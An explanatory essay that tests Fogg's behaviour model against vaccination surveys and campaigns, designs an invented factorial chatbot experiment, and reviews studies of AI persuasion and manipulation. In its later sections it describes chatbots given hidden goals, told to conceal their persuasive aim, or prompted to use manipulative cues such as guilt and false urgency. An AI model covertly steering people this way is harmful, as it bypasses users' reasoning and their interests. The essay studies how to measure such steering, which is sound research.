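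Of the 1,552 caregivers who had seen no message, 296 reported a vaccinated girl, and motivation and ability predicted which caregivers did so at least as accurately as in the group that had seen one. If seeing a message is the trigger, this conflicts with a strict reading of Fogg's model, in which nobody acts without a trigger. On that reading, the last column of the table should be all zeros, and motivation and ability should make no difference there.

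Agha and Nsofor call the finding counterintuitive and advise caution. They suggest that without a strong external trigger, people's own motivation and ability have more influence on what they do. This is plausible, but it isn't quite Fogg's model, in which extra motivation can make up for low ability but not for a missing trigger. An explanation closer to Fogg's model is that the messages may have worked as sparks and facilitators, giving reluctant caregivers a reason and telling others where to go, which would narrow the gaps among people who saw them. The caregivers who saw no message would then have had some other trigger, such as a teacher or a nurse.

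The paper also reports an interaction between all three factors, with an odds ratio of 2.30, and presents it as evidence for the multiplicative effect that the model implies. But the same analysis gives odds ratios of 0.65 for the interaction between motivation and exposure to messages and 0.41 for the one between ability and exposure. All three interactions apply to a caregiver who is high on both motivation and ability, and their product (0.65 × 0.41 × 2.30) is about 0.61. If the terms have their usual coding, seeing a message went with a smaller increase in the odds for these caregivers than for those low on both factors, whereas Fogg's model predicts a larger increase.

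### What the answers can't establish

Nigeria began its HPV vaccination campaign in October 2023, and the survey took place a year later. A girl could have had the vaccine at any time since the launch, but the question about messages covered only the last three months. A caregiver whose daughter had the vaccine at school in the spring and who noticed an advertisement in September would count as someone who saw a message and acted, even though she saw the message after the vaccination.

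Ability has the same problem. Caregivers who have taken a girl for the vaccine know where to get it because they have been there, and people who use contraception may find it easy because they are used to it. In *Misleading tests of health behavior theories*, Weinstein (2007) argues that correlational studies overestimate the accuracy of such theories, especially for behaviours that people have to repeat, such as using condoms or taking medication. Three of the four behaviours in the 2022 study have to be repeated.

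All of these outcomes are also self-reported. A respondent who tends to agree with survey questions might report seeing a message, caring about the vaccine and having a vaccinated girl, which would produce the expected associations even if none of the three were true. This possibility is worth taking seriously because 87.5% of caregivers with no formal education reported a vaccinated girl, compared with 39.9% of those with a postgraduate degree. Agha and Nsofor think social desirability is unlikely to explain this, and suggest that the campaign reached less educated caregivers more often and met less scepticism from them. Clinic records could show whether the girls were vaccinated. Another survey based on the model, *Determinants of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Acceptance among Caregivers in Nigeria*, measured only whether caregivers expected the girl to get the vaccine, which is not a target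 behaviour.

In *Effects of a multimedia campaign to increase human papillomavirus vaccine acceptance*, Agha, Francis and colleagues (2025) explicitly use remembering an advertisement as a measure of the trigger. Among 611 caregivers in and around Dhaka, Bangladesh, the vaccination rate was 13.7% for those who had seen no message, 40.1% for those who had seen one to three, and 61.2% for those who had seen more. When the researchers added messages to their analysis, the odds ratio for motivation fell from 1.92 to 1.48 and was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that the messages may have worked partly by increasing motivation. If so, their measure of the trigger also includes some of the effect of motivation.

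They also ask whether some caregivers saw messages and forgot them. People who already care about a vaccine are probably more likely to notice and remember an advertisement for it. A trigger in Fogg's sense has to arrive when the person could act, and a question about the last three months can't show whether one did. A chatbot transcript is better here because it shows exactly when each request came.

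### Campaigns and trials

Evaluations of campaigns designed with the model come closer to testing cause and effect. *Evaluating a Behavioral Insights–Informed Social Media Campaign to Increase HPV Vaccination* (Agha, Nsofor and Zeng, 2026) compared Nigerian areas where social media advertisements and trained pharmacists encouraged vaccination with areas that had neither. Between April and November 2025, the reported vaccination rate rose from 55.6% to 62.3% in the campaign areas and from 51.6% to 56.2% in the others, so the campaign areas gained 2.1 percentage points more. Adjusting for differences in who answered the surveys raised this estimate to 8.9 points (confidence interval 3.0 to 14.9).

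The adjustment made the estimate four times larger, so the result depends heavily on whether the researchers adjusted for the right things. They also chose the areas themselves instead of assigning them at random, surveyed different people each time, and had no earlier figures to show whether vaccination had been rising at the same rate in both. They acknowledge these limits and don't present the result as firm proof of cause.

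Motivation and ability also rose more in the campaign areas, but knowledge of the right age for vaccination didn't. This fits Fogg's view that information alone does little to change behaviour. But the campaign gave people reasons, told them where to go and urged them to act at the same time, so even a perfect estimate of its effect wouldn't show whether all three were necessary.

The same is true of the social media campaign evaluated in *Impact of behavioral insights-informed social media campaigns on HPV vaccination in Bangladesh* (Agha, 2026). Its themes, such as the idea that the vaccine promises girls a brighter future, came from a survey based on Fogg's model. Advertisements aimed at caregivers living near particular schools added an estimated 11.8 percentage points to the vaccination rate, and a version that covered whole regions added 5.3. Schools were assigned to the targeted campaign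 at random, which improves on the Nigerian design. However, caregivers joined the survey by responding to advertisements, and the baseline survey reached only 159 of the planned 500 people in the control group.

At least one randomised trial has also tested an intervention built on the model. *The implementation of online and offline hybrid weight management approach* describes a pilot trial in Hainan, China, of a programme that helped pregnant women manage their weight, partly through the messaging app WeChat. The programme had components for motivation, ability and triggers, which the trial again tested as a package. Testing the model itself would require varying the three separately, which none of these studies did.

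### Could any result count against the model?

Fogg's rule that inaction always means a missing element can explain any outcome after the fact. About one in ten surveyed healthcare workers with high motivation and high ability had not received the COVID-19 vaccine, and a missing trigger could explain this. A quarter of those who were low on both had received it, which could mean they were still above the model's threshold for action. Another trigger could explain why the caregivers who hadn't seen a message acted anyway. Any of these explanations may be true, but the surveys didn't measure the factors they rely on, and similar explanations would have been available if the numbers had been different.

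The choice of questions can also make the model harder to disprove. Before surveying people about COVID-19 vaccination, Agha, Nsofor and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral Insights from Vaccine Adoption in Nigeria*, tried out their questionnaire on about 100 people. One question, about whether friends and family would think poorly of a vaccinated person, didn't show the expected relationship with vaccination. They replaced it with a question that did, about whether most people the respondent knew had been vaccinated. Replacing a weak question is normal practice, but if researchers keep only the questions that correlate with behaviour in the right direction, finding the same correlation later is poor evidence for the theory.

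The main survey, of 957 Nigerians, had a separate question for each motivator and each barrier to ability. Hope, pleasure and social acceptance predicted vaccination, but fear, pain and social rejection didn't. Among the barriers, cost mattered, and so did whether the vaccine was available at places people routinely visited. These results are useful to someone planning a campaign, but they can't be evidence against Fogg's model, because it doesn't predict which motivators will matter for which behaviour.

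Hagger, Gucciardi and Chatzisarantis, in *On Nomological Validity and Auxiliary Assumptions*, argue that researchers should test a theory's predictions together, as a network. For Fogg's model, this would mean measuring motivation and ability before anyone acts, fixing in advance what counts as high, and recording each trigger as an event with a time. Several predictions could then fail:

- People who receive no trigger should not act, however motivated and able they are.
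- A trigger should change behaviour more among people who are high on both factors than among people who are low on both.
- Making a behaviour easier should never make people less likely to do it.

If the first prediction failed, a defender of the model could point to an unnoticed trigger, such as a sudden memory. Researchers would therefore have to state beforehand what counts as a trigger and how they will look for other triggers.

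### Comparison with COM-B

COM-B, a model that many public health researchers use, explains behaviour by capability, opportunity and motivation. *Comparing Fogg Behavior Model and COM-B*, a blog post by a practitioner who prefers COM-B, points out that Fogg's ability covers parts of both capability, which includes knowledge and skills, and opportunity, which includes time, money and social norms. Agha's surveys would count both knowing where to get the HPV vaccine and being able to afford the trip as ability. COM-B treats the first as capability and the second as opportunity, and a lack of each needs a different remedy.

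COM-B also has no separate place for the trigger. The blog post treats the trigger as one of many techniques for changing behaviour, not as a necessary condition, so caregivers who acted without seeing a message don't contradict COM-B. But COM-B is no easier to refute than Fogg's model, because a researcher can explain inaction by a missing opportunity as easily as by a missing trigger.

Whether COM-B or Fogg's model is more useful depends on the behaviour. *Psychosocial Correlates of Sedentary Behavior Reduction Readiness Relevant to Zero-Time Exercise*, a 2026 survey of Chinese adults with desk jobs, treats the two as complementary, with COM-B describing the wider conditions and Fogg's model describing the moment when someone starts to act. *The Behavioral Intervention Technology Model* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2014) describes Fogg's model as very useful for small, clearly defined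 behaviours but too narrow for goals such as treating depression or insomnia. Fogg's model is better suited to signing a petition at the end of a chat than to most of the behaviours in Agha's surveys, because signing is a small, clearly defined behaviour and the request comes at a known moment.

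## How to build a chatbot experiment from the model

Researchers can fairly easily use a chatbot to vary motivation, ability and triggers separately, which none of the surveys and campaigns did. They can write instructions for the chatbot that include or leave out motivating talk, practical help and a direct request to act, then randomly assign people to the combinations. This is a factorial trial, a design that *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces to farm research in the 1840s. Three treatments, each present or absent, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, which statisticians call cells.

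The example in this section, including its figures, is invented. A city council offers free home energy checks, in which a surveyor visits to look for draughts and wasted heat. Residents can talk to a chatbot on the council's website, and the researchers want to know what makes them book a check.

### The target behaviour and what people would do anyway

The target behaviour is submitting the booking form by midnight on the day of the chat. The council's booking system records this. Without the deadline, a resident who books three weeks later on a neighbour's advice would count as a success for the chatbot.

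All participants should first see the same page, which lists the energy check among other council services, with a booking link that stays visible throughout. Some residents would book without any encouragement, and the experiment can count them only if everyone is able to book. If the link appeared only in the chatbot's request, participants who got no request couldn't book, and the request would seem necessary whether or not Fogg is right. A visible link is arguably a weak trigger, so the groups without a request still get some trigger.

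Before the chat, the researchers also ask residents how much they want an energy check, whether they have had one, and what they would like to do about their heating. Adjusting for these answers makes the estimates more precise by removing differences between people that are unrelated to the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues measured support for the petition before the conversation and adjusted for it in the same way. The answers also let researchers see whether a chatbot wins over reluctant people or only prompts those who were already keen.

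### Keeping the three treatments apart

The motivating talk covers the resident's winter bills and cold rooms. For the practical help, the chatbot explains what the visit involves, finds available appointments and fills in the address. The request is a single sentence asking whether the resident would like to book now. Groups that get neither the motivating talk nor the practical help instead chat about other council services for the same number of turns, so that conversation length doesn't differ.

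A chatbot told to motivate people tends to end with a request such as "so why not book today?" "Shall I fill in the form for you?" is also a request, although it looks like help. The instruction has to forbid such sentences, and the website's software should insert the real request, in the same words and at the same point each time. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) point out in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* that an instruction guides a chatbot's behaviour only indirectly, so the chatbot may still stray from it.

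Coders who don't know which group a conversation came from should therefore read a sample of transcripts and count the reasons, the practical help and the requests. If a fifth of the "talk only" conversations contain a request, some of the apparent effect of talk is due to those requests. Researchers should still analyse everyone in their original group and report how often the chatbot departed from its instructions. The chatbot may have made requests more often to residents who sounded keen, so dropping those conversations could leave a less keen group than the one assigned at random.

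### Measuring motivation and ability before the request

Randomising the help can show that it increases bookings, but not that it does so by making booking easier. Residents might book because they feel they owe the chatbot something for its help, which would mean the help raised their motivation. After the talk or help, but before the request, the researchers therefore ask residents how much they want the check and how easy it would be to book one that day.

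It matters whether participants rate their motivation before or after they have the chance to act. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second study, participants had the chance to sign a petition before they rated how strongly they had experienced psychological mechanisms such as emotion or anticipated regret. Someone who has just signed may remember being more moved than they were.

Asking beforehand has a different drawback, because "How much do you want an energy check?" could remind people to book one. The researchers can ask only a random half of each group and compare the two halves' booking rates. If the rates differ, the questions changed behaviour, and the half that wasn't asked gives the cleaner estimate of the chatbot's effect.

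### Counting the act and following up

The booking system can supply the outcome for everyone, including people who closed the chat halfway through, whereas a survey gets no outcome from people who leave early. In Hackenburg and colleagues' two studies, 4.0% and 2.9% of participants left after assignment, and the analysis excluded them. The researchers found no evidence that the dropout rate differed between chatbot models or persuasion strategies, so excluding these participants probably caused little bias. But a pushy chatbot could drive away the people least likely to act, and excluding them would make it look more persuasive.

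A booking also may not lead to a visit. A month later, the council's records show who was at home when the surveyor called, who had cancelled, and whether people in the other groups had booked in the meantime. Suppose 24% of one group and 5% of another book on the day, but after three months the totals are 26% and 20%. In that case, the chatbot mainly got people to book sooner.

Effects can also look different from one follow-up to the next. *Effectiveness of the Components of a Digital Multiple Health Behavior Change Intervention* reports a factorial trial of digital support for people who sought help online. A mindfulness component appeared to reduce the odds of having stopped smoking at two months (odds ratio 0.35), but less clearly at four months. A motivation component increased the odds at four months (odds ratio 2.4), although the interval, from 0.98 to 5.99, just includes no effect.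 A trial that stopped at two months would have given a worse impression of mindfulness and might have missed the effect of motivation.

### Which comparison group answers which question

The group that gets no motivating talk, help or request has a neutral chat. This chat is a good comparison for some purposes, but researchers can also compare a persuasive chatbot with no chat, a written text or a human persuader, depending on the question they want to answer.

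| Comparison group | What the difference measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | How much dealing with the chatbot changes what people do | Whether the persuasion did it, or just spending time with a chatbot |
| Neutral chat of the same length | How much the persuasive content changes what people do | Whether a leaflet would have worked as well |
| Static text with the same arguments | What conversation adds to the arguments | How much the text itself steers people |
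| Human persuader | Whether the chatbot is more effective than a person | How much either of them steers people |

A control group that has no chat fits the definition of steering most closely. A control group that has a neutral chat is better for testing Fogg's model, because the groups then differ only in the treatments. The neutral topic has to be chosen carefully, because it could also affect what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues used fluoride, recycling, antibiotics and artificial sweeteners. These topics are unlikely to affect whether people sign most petitions, though a chat about recycling could make someone more likely to sign one about the climate.

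The remaining two comparisons can hide steering completely. If a chatbot and a leaflet both raise bookings from 1% to 12%, the difference between them is zero, even though each raised bookings by 11 percentage points. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations with Google's Gemini 3 Pro to information cards that participants turned over. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures the difference between the chatbot's effect and that of one-sided reading. If the cards persuaded anyone, this difference understates the chatbot's total effect.

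A human persuader needs the same information and time as the chatbot, and a similar incentive to succeed, or the comparison will partly measure differences in those conditions. Including a group with human persuaders is worth the cost when the choice is between a chatbot and paid canvassers. The council has no canvassers, so a static page is more useful to add.

### An invented result

Suppose the experiment produces these booking rates:

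| Treatment | No request | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor help | 1% | 5% |
| Motivating talk | 1% | 9% |
| Practical help | 1% | 12% |
| Both | 2% | 24% |

With a request, the rate is 5% without talk or help. Talk alone adds 4 percentage points and help alone adds 7. If these effects added up, both together would give 5 + 4 + 7 = 16%. The actual rate is 24%, an excess of 8 points. Without a request, talk and help each add nothing on their own, so the additive prediction is 1% and the excess is 1 point. The difference between the two excesses, 8 − 1 = 7 points, is the three-way contrast. It measures how much more talk and help reinforce each other when there is a request.

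Researchers often report a treatment's average effect, called its main effect. For talk, this is the average of four differences: 4 points with a request alone, 12 with a request and help, 0 with neither and 1 with help alone. The average is 4.25 points, which is close to only one of the four differences. Walwyn and colleagues trace the popularity of factorial trials in British medicine partly to Richard Peto, who argued in 1978 that they give "two independent answers for the price of one". This approach works well for two unrelated drugs, but here the researchers want to know whether the treatments depend on each other, so they need the separate rates as well as the averages.

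### How many people it takes

Chance alone will produce some excess in almost any experiment. Researchers usually want enough participants for 80% power, which means an 80% probability of detecting an effect of the expected size if it exists. They also accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. For a contrast between percentages, an approximate formula is:

*people per cell = (1.96 + 0.84)² × sum of p(1 − p) over the cells ÷ (size of the contrast)²*

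Here *p* is the expected rate in each cell, written as a fraction. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The four cells with a request have expected rates of 0.05, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.24, so p(1 − p) adds up to about 0.417 across them. Detecting the 8-point excess takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.417 ÷ 0.08², or about 510 people per cell.

For the three-way contrast, the sum over all eight cells is about 0.467 and the contrast is 0.07, so the experiment needs about 750 people per cell, or 6,000 in all. By comparison, about 280 people per cell are enough to show that a request on its own raises bookings from 1% to 5%. Interactions need more people because they are differences between differences, and every cell adds its own random error. If the true three-way contrast were 3.5 points instead of 7, the experiment would need roughly four times as many people, or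 24,000.

In 1935 the statistician Jerzy Neyman complained that interactions were "practically undetectable" in factorial experiments, and Frank Yates replied that no other kind of experiment could assess them. Both points hold up reasonably well for a chatbot experiment. A laboratory study with 40 people per cell would have little chance of detecting the three-way contrast, but recruiting 6,000 people is feasible online, where Hackenburg and colleagues' second study had 9,950.

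Walwyn and colleagues explain that factorial experiments measure interactions as precisely as main effects, as textbooks sometimes say, when both follow Yates's definitions. Dividing the three-way contrast by four, as those definitions require, gives an interaction of 1.75 points. The standard error shrinks by the same factor, so the interaction is no easier to detect. It is still smaller than the main effects of talk (4.25 points), help (5.75) and the request (11.25).

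Testing several effects at once requires a still larger sample, because each test is another chance of a false positive. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025), which concerns racial discrimination in access to justice, gives 720 as the total sample needed for 80% power to detect two main effects and their interaction if each test has its own 5% false-positive rate. The total rises to 1,056 if the 5% has to cover all the tests together. Choosing one contrast as the main test before the energy study starts can avoid much of this increase.

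### The excess depends on the scale

The additive prediction of 16% assumes that effects add up in percentage points. Many researchers analyse yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, which adds effects to the logarithm of the odds. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the underlying number, so "no interaction" then means that each treatment multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

At a rate of 5%, the odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Talk raises the rate to 9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.88, and help raises it to 12%, which multiplies them by about 2.59. If these effects multiply, doing both gives odds of 0.053 × 1.88 × 2.59, or about 0.256, which is a rate of about 20%. The excess falls from 8 points to less than 4, even though the data haven't changed.

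*Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines interaction separately for differences, for the logarithm of the risk and for the logarithm of the odds. If talk and help each multiplied the risk, meaning the booking rate, the prediction would be 5% × 1.8 × 2.4, or about 22%. So the observed 24% could be 8, 4 or 2 points above expectation, depending on whether the researchers add the effects as differences, as log odds or as log risks.

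On the log-odds scale, the three-way contrast even changes sign. With a request, the odds of booking in the group that gets both talk and help are about 1.2 times what we would expect if the two effects simply added on that scale. Without a request, the odds are about twice what we would expect, because 2% of that group book, compared with 1% in each of the other groups. On this scale, then, talk and help reinforce each other more when nobody asks. With 750 people per group, that conclusion rests on about 15 bookings in one group and seven or eight in each of the others, so it would be very uncertain. But a researcher who wanted to find the opposite of what Fogg's model suggests could present it as a finding.

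Detecting the smaller excess that remains on the log-odds scale also takes a larger sample, about 8,700 people per cell compared with 510 for the excess in percentage points.

The researchers must therefore choose the scale before they see any results and preregister it by publishing it in a dated plan. Percentage points are the better choice for measuring steering because they show how many people in every 100 were steered. The council needs a figure such as 24 bookings per 100 residents, not the logarithm of the odds. Hackenburg and colleagues also analysed signatures on the percentage scale and used a logistic model as a check. Researchers who prefer a logistic model can still calculate additive interactions from it, as *Quantifying and estimating additive measures of interaction from case-control data* (2017) does for studies of disease.

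### Why sharp thresholds give smooth rates

Even if the activation threshold is sharp, a small improvement in motivation can lead some people to book if people start at different distances from the threshold. Everyone would suddenly book at once only if they all started at the same distance.

Suppose each resident has a single score that combines motivation and ability, and books if that score is above a fixed threshold when the request arrives. One resident is just below the threshold, and another, who rents a room and can't change the heating, is far below it. If talk raises every score by the same small amount, only residents who were within that amount below the threshold change their behaviour. The booking rate rises by their share of all residents, so in a large group with varied scores, plotting the rate against the size of the increase gives a smooth curve.

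This also explains some of the excess. If the scores follow a bell curve with only 5% of residents above the line, the number of people at each score rises from the line toward the middle of the curve. Talk and help together lift people from lower scores over the line than either does alone, and more people have those lower scores. If talk alone raises the share above the line to 9% and help alone raises it to 12%, adding the two increases in score raises it to about 19%. That is 3 points above the additive prediction of 16%, although talk and help don't reinforce each other's effect on any person's score.

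If 80% of residents had started above the line, the same two pushes would produce less than the additive prediction, because few people would be left to move. The excess in percentage points therefore depends partly on how many people were already close to acting, so it can't by itself show that motivation and ability multiply each other.

### Results that would count against the model

An additive result wouldn't refute Fogg's model, because the model doesn't predict how many people need both talk and help. Its predictions about the request and the direction of each effect are clearer.

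In the example, the request adds 4 percentage points in the group with neither aid, 8 with talk, 11 with help and 22 with both, as the model predicts. If it had added only 3 points in the group with both aids, while most of that group still hadn't booked, the result would count against the model. A small increase would be weak evidence against it if 95% had already booked before the request, because hardly anyone would be left to persuade.

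The groups without a request are a harder test of the model. Their booking rates should hardly change, however persuasive or helpful the chatbot is. The rise from 1% to 2% in the example is consistent with this, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.2 to 2.2 points, which includes zero. A rise to 10% would count against the model if it was larger than the effect the researchers had decided beforehand to accept from the link alone.

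Making the booking easier should also never reduce bookings. A trial of text messages for 1,571 smokers, which Walwyn and colleagues reanalyse, shows that combining kinds of help can lower the success rate. The trial was based on COM-B and randomised messages meant to improve capability, opportunity and motivation in a 2 × 2 × 2 design. One month after assignment, 1,310 of the smokers reported whether they had been abstinent for seven days. Ignoring the motivation messages, the abstinence rate was 41% among smokers who got neither capability nor opportunity messages, 43% among those who got only one of the two, and 31% among those who got both. The rate was lowest, at 29%, among smokers who got all three kinds, compared with 39% among those who got none.

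This interaction would appear on any scale, because adding capability messages helped slightly in one group and hurt in the other. Its meaning for COM-B is less clear. Smokers may have found the combined messages tiresome and stopped reading them or lost the will to quit. If a similar drop occurred in the energy study, the ratings taken before the request would help to explain it. If residents who got both aids said they were less motivated, the treatment failed and the model could still be right. If they said they were more motivated and found booking easier, but booked less often, that would count against the model.

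### The amount of steering and the harm

With both aids and a request, 24% of residents book the energy check, compared with 1% after a neutral chat without a request, so the steering is 23 percentage points. It would still be 23 points if the energy check were really a sales visit from a boiler company that had paid for the chatbot.

In a blog post on its research, Google DeepMind (2026) distinguishes beneficial persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits their vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. This leaves open how to classify a trick that fails, or one that leads someone to a choice that is good for them. Akbulut and colleagues at the company address this by separating two kinds of harm. *Process harm* comes from trying to bypass a person's reasoning, whether or not the attempt works.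 *Outcome harm* occurs if the person then believes or does something against their own interest.

Researchers can look for process harm in transcripts, but they have to study people to find outcome harm. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on public policy, 30.3% of the chatbot's replies contained at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency, when the researchers instructed it to use them. When they gave it only a hidden goal, 8.8% did. The frequency of these cues did not consistently predict how often the chatbot changed beliefs or behaviour.

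To judge harm in the energy study, the researchers would need to know at least what the residents wanted, what they knew about the chatbot's aim, and how they felt about the booking later. The questions before the chat cover the residents' goals. A resident who wanted lower bills probably welcomed the booking. The researchers would need to look more closely at a booking by someone who had said they didn't want strangers in the house, but it wouldn't prove harm, because the resident may have heard a good reason to change their mind during the chat.

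Disclosure can be a fourth randomised treatment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that exposes manipulation to users, and defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. In the sales version of the energy check, the researchers could tell half the residents, chosen at random, that the chatbot is meant to secure bookings and who pays for the visit. If disclosure cut the rate in the group with both aids from 24% to 10%, then 14 percentage points of the steering depended on residents not knowing these facts. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, so their results concern undisclosed persuasion.

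Telling people about a dark pattern isn't necessarily enough to protect them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues preregistered separate measures of whether participants noticed a dark pattern and whether they went along with it, because people may do both. The EU AI Act's recital on manipulation, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also covers techniques that people are aware of but can't resist.

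Researchers have to measure regret at the follow-up. Comparing regret only among people who booked isn't a randomised comparison, because different kinds of people book in each group. It is better to count regretted bookings among everyone assigned to a group. If a quarter of those who booked after the full treatment regret it, that is 6 regretted bookings per 100 residents in that group. If nobody in the neutral-chat group regrets booking, the chatbot has caused 6 additional regretted bookings per 100 residents and 17 additional bookings that people are happy with. The researchers should also ask those who didn't book whether they wish they had, since people also lose out when a chatbot encourages them too little.

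European regulation gives companies a reason to make such measurements. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says harmful manipulation is one of four risks that providers must always assess under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls for evaluations with internal validity, which providers can show through adequate samples and statistical power, control of confounding variables and repeated tests with different prompts. For external validity, they can document how the test differs from the real world. The code doesn't specify which situations to test, and CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a taskforce of signatory companies that was still discussing how to define realistic scenarios.

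Researchers can't ethically make those scenarios fully realistic. Akbulut and colleagues note that the AI Act's ban applies only to practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, which nobody may deliberately inflict on participants. They used invented food supplements, investment funds and charities, and small sums of bonus money, and afterwards gave participants an explanation and a compulsory quiz on it. Participants could lose little by following the chatbot's advice, so the results are weaker evidence about high-stakes decisions. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human AI systems* adds that current evaluations tend to assume all users are alike. In the energy study, even with 17 satisfied bookings per 100 residents, a small group, such as older people living alone, could regret most of their bookings.

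## Experiments in which chatbots asked people to sign or donate

The petition experiments measured steering by comparing whole persuasive conversations with neutral ones. They didn't vary motivation, ability and the trigger separately, whereas the energy study would. Kobi Hackenburg, who leads research on AI persuasion at the UK AI Security Institute, ran the experiments with four colleagues in September 2025 and March 2026. He also led a project that compared chatbots with human persuaders, including professional fundraisers.

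### Signing a real petition

The two experiments involved 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Each experiment randomly assigned every participant one of eight real petitions. Six petitions appeared in both experiments, on subjects such as pig farming, facial recognition and asylum seekers' right to work. The other two were about nuclear war and banks' role in the climate crisis in the first experiment, and about disabled children and economic inequality in the second.

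Participants rated their support for the petition and its sponsor, then talked with a chatbot for two to ten turns. About a fifth of them had the neutral conversation. Everyone rated their support again before the petition form appeared in a pop-up window, which passed the person's name and email address to the petition's website.

The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used some newer language models, instructions designed to get people to act, and the two new petitions. Any of these changes could explain the larger effect.

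In the first experiment, participants could also give part of their study bonus, which was between £0.50 and £4, to the organisation behind the petition. They could then click a button to earn the organisation 3p a click, up to £3. The chatbots increased donations and clicking too, but by less than they increased signing. This fits Fogg's model, since a donation costs money and 100 clicks take time and effort. But the chatbots were instructed to win a signature, so participants may simply have done what the chatbot asked. A rise in the share of a bonus that people give away also isn't directly comparable with a rise in the share of people who sign.

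### The control group saw the same form

Everyone saw the pop-up window, so the effects on signing measure how much a persuasive conversation adds when the final trigger is the same. They can't show whether people need a trigger to sign, because every group had one. They also can't separate motivation from ability.

The groups did differ in the requests they got before the form appeared. A chatbot told to win a signature will usually ask for one, and the neutral chatbot had no reason to. Participants could agree to sign but could not do so until the form appeared. Someone who had typed "yes, I'll sign" then had a promise to keep, a source of motivation that the control group lacked.

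The same pop-up may also have worked better as a trigger after a persuasive conversation. Someone who has spent seven minutes discussing the treatment of pigs will recognise the form at once, but someone who has been discussing recycling may take it for another page of the survey and close it. Some of the effect could therefore come from the trigger.

### Signatures and attitudes

The conversations also increased support for the petitions, but the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were almost unrelated. Their correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). The researchers looked for this correlation in the first experiment only after seeing the data, but they preregistered the analysis for the second, which makes the result more convincing. Random error tends to weaken correlations between estimated effects,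 especially when the true effects don't differ much, so these figures don't prove that the effects on attitudes and behaviour are independent.

Information seems to explain part of the difference between the effects on attitudes and on signing. Conversations that gave people more information changed their attitudes more, as earlier studies had found, but the researchers found no evidence that information made people more likely to sign.

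This supports Fogg's doubts about the path from information to attitudes to behaviour, particularly the step from attitudes to behaviour. It also creates a problem for testing the model with attitude questions. The survey asked how much people supported the petition, which isn't the same as how motivated they were to sign it. Someone can go from vaguely intending to help the pigs to wanting to do it now without changing their answer on a seven-point scale of support. The conversations may therefore have increased motivation that the questionnaire didn't measure, but without a separate measure of motivation this is only a guess.

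### Eight persuasion strategies

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,000 people to each of eight strategies and about 2,000 to the neutral chat. The right-hand column of the table shows one way to fit the strategies to Fogg's model.

| Strategy | What the chatbot tries to do | Closest element in Fogg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images of injustice | Motivation (a spark, if it comes with a request) |
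| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to sign | Ability (a facilitator, if it comes with a request) |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Motivation, through belonging |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to an intention and then a pledge | Motivation, through a chain of small triggers |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Motivation, through fear |
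| Information about the issue | Show that the cause is important and urgent | Motivation, through hope or fear |
| Information about impact | Show how individual actions lead to results | Motivation, through hope |
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | Any of them |

The eight strategies increased signing by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. With groups of this size, the best and worst of eight equally effective strategies would typically differ by about four points by chance, so the real differences are probably smaller than the 7.5 points observed. The least effective strategy had about two thirds of the effect of the most effective one, so most of the effect must come from something the strategies share, such as several minutes of attention to the cause or a chatbot's attempts to get a signature.

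The narrow range doesn't show that motivation and ability matter equally, because six of the seven separate strategies work mainly on motivation and nobody made the form longer or shorter. Planning is also hard to classify as ability. A plan such as "when I finish this chat, I'll sign" ties the act to a cue, so it could equally count as setting up a trigger. Such a plan is of little use when the form appears a minute later, but it might matter much more if people had to remember to sign the next day.

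Fogg's distinction between sparks and facilitators implies that emotional appeals should work best on people who could easily sign but don't much want to, while practical planning should work best on people who want to sign but find it hard. Two strategies could have the same average effect while working on different people, so the averages alone can't test this prediction.

### Why the effect was concentrated among supporters

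The chatbots changed behaviour mostly among people who already supported the petition, defined in the first experiment as those who scored above 5 on the seven-point scale. This fits Fogg's activation threshold well. Many of these supporters were presumably just below the threshold, willing in principle but not quite willing enough to give an email address. People who disliked the petition were much further below it, and a few minutes of conversation didn't bring them up to it.

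The researchers' explanation is that changing people's minds and getting them to act are distinct processes, which have different mechanisms and affect different people. Political campaigners similarly distinguish persuasion, which wins new supporters, from mobilisation, which gets existing supporters to act. On this account, the chatbots mostly mobilised people.

Both accounts fit the data, but the threshold account also predicts that a persuasive conversation should have the largest effect on moderate supporters and a smaller effect on the keenest, most of whom should already be above the threshold and sign even after the neutral chat. Comparing people above 5 with everyone else can't reveal such a peak, and neither can the main analysis of the second experiment, which allowed the effect only to rise or fall steadily with support.

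Some of the contrast between persuasion and mobilisation could also come from the scales used to measure them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a persuasive conversation multiplies everyone's odds of signing by 2.25. If 40% of supporters and 5% of other people would sign after a neutral chat, 60% and about 11% would sign after the persuasive one. The chatbot adds 20 percentage points in one group and 6 in the other, although its effect on the odds is identical. Attitude scales instead limit the change among supporters, because a supporter who starts at 6 on a seven-point scale can rise by only one point.

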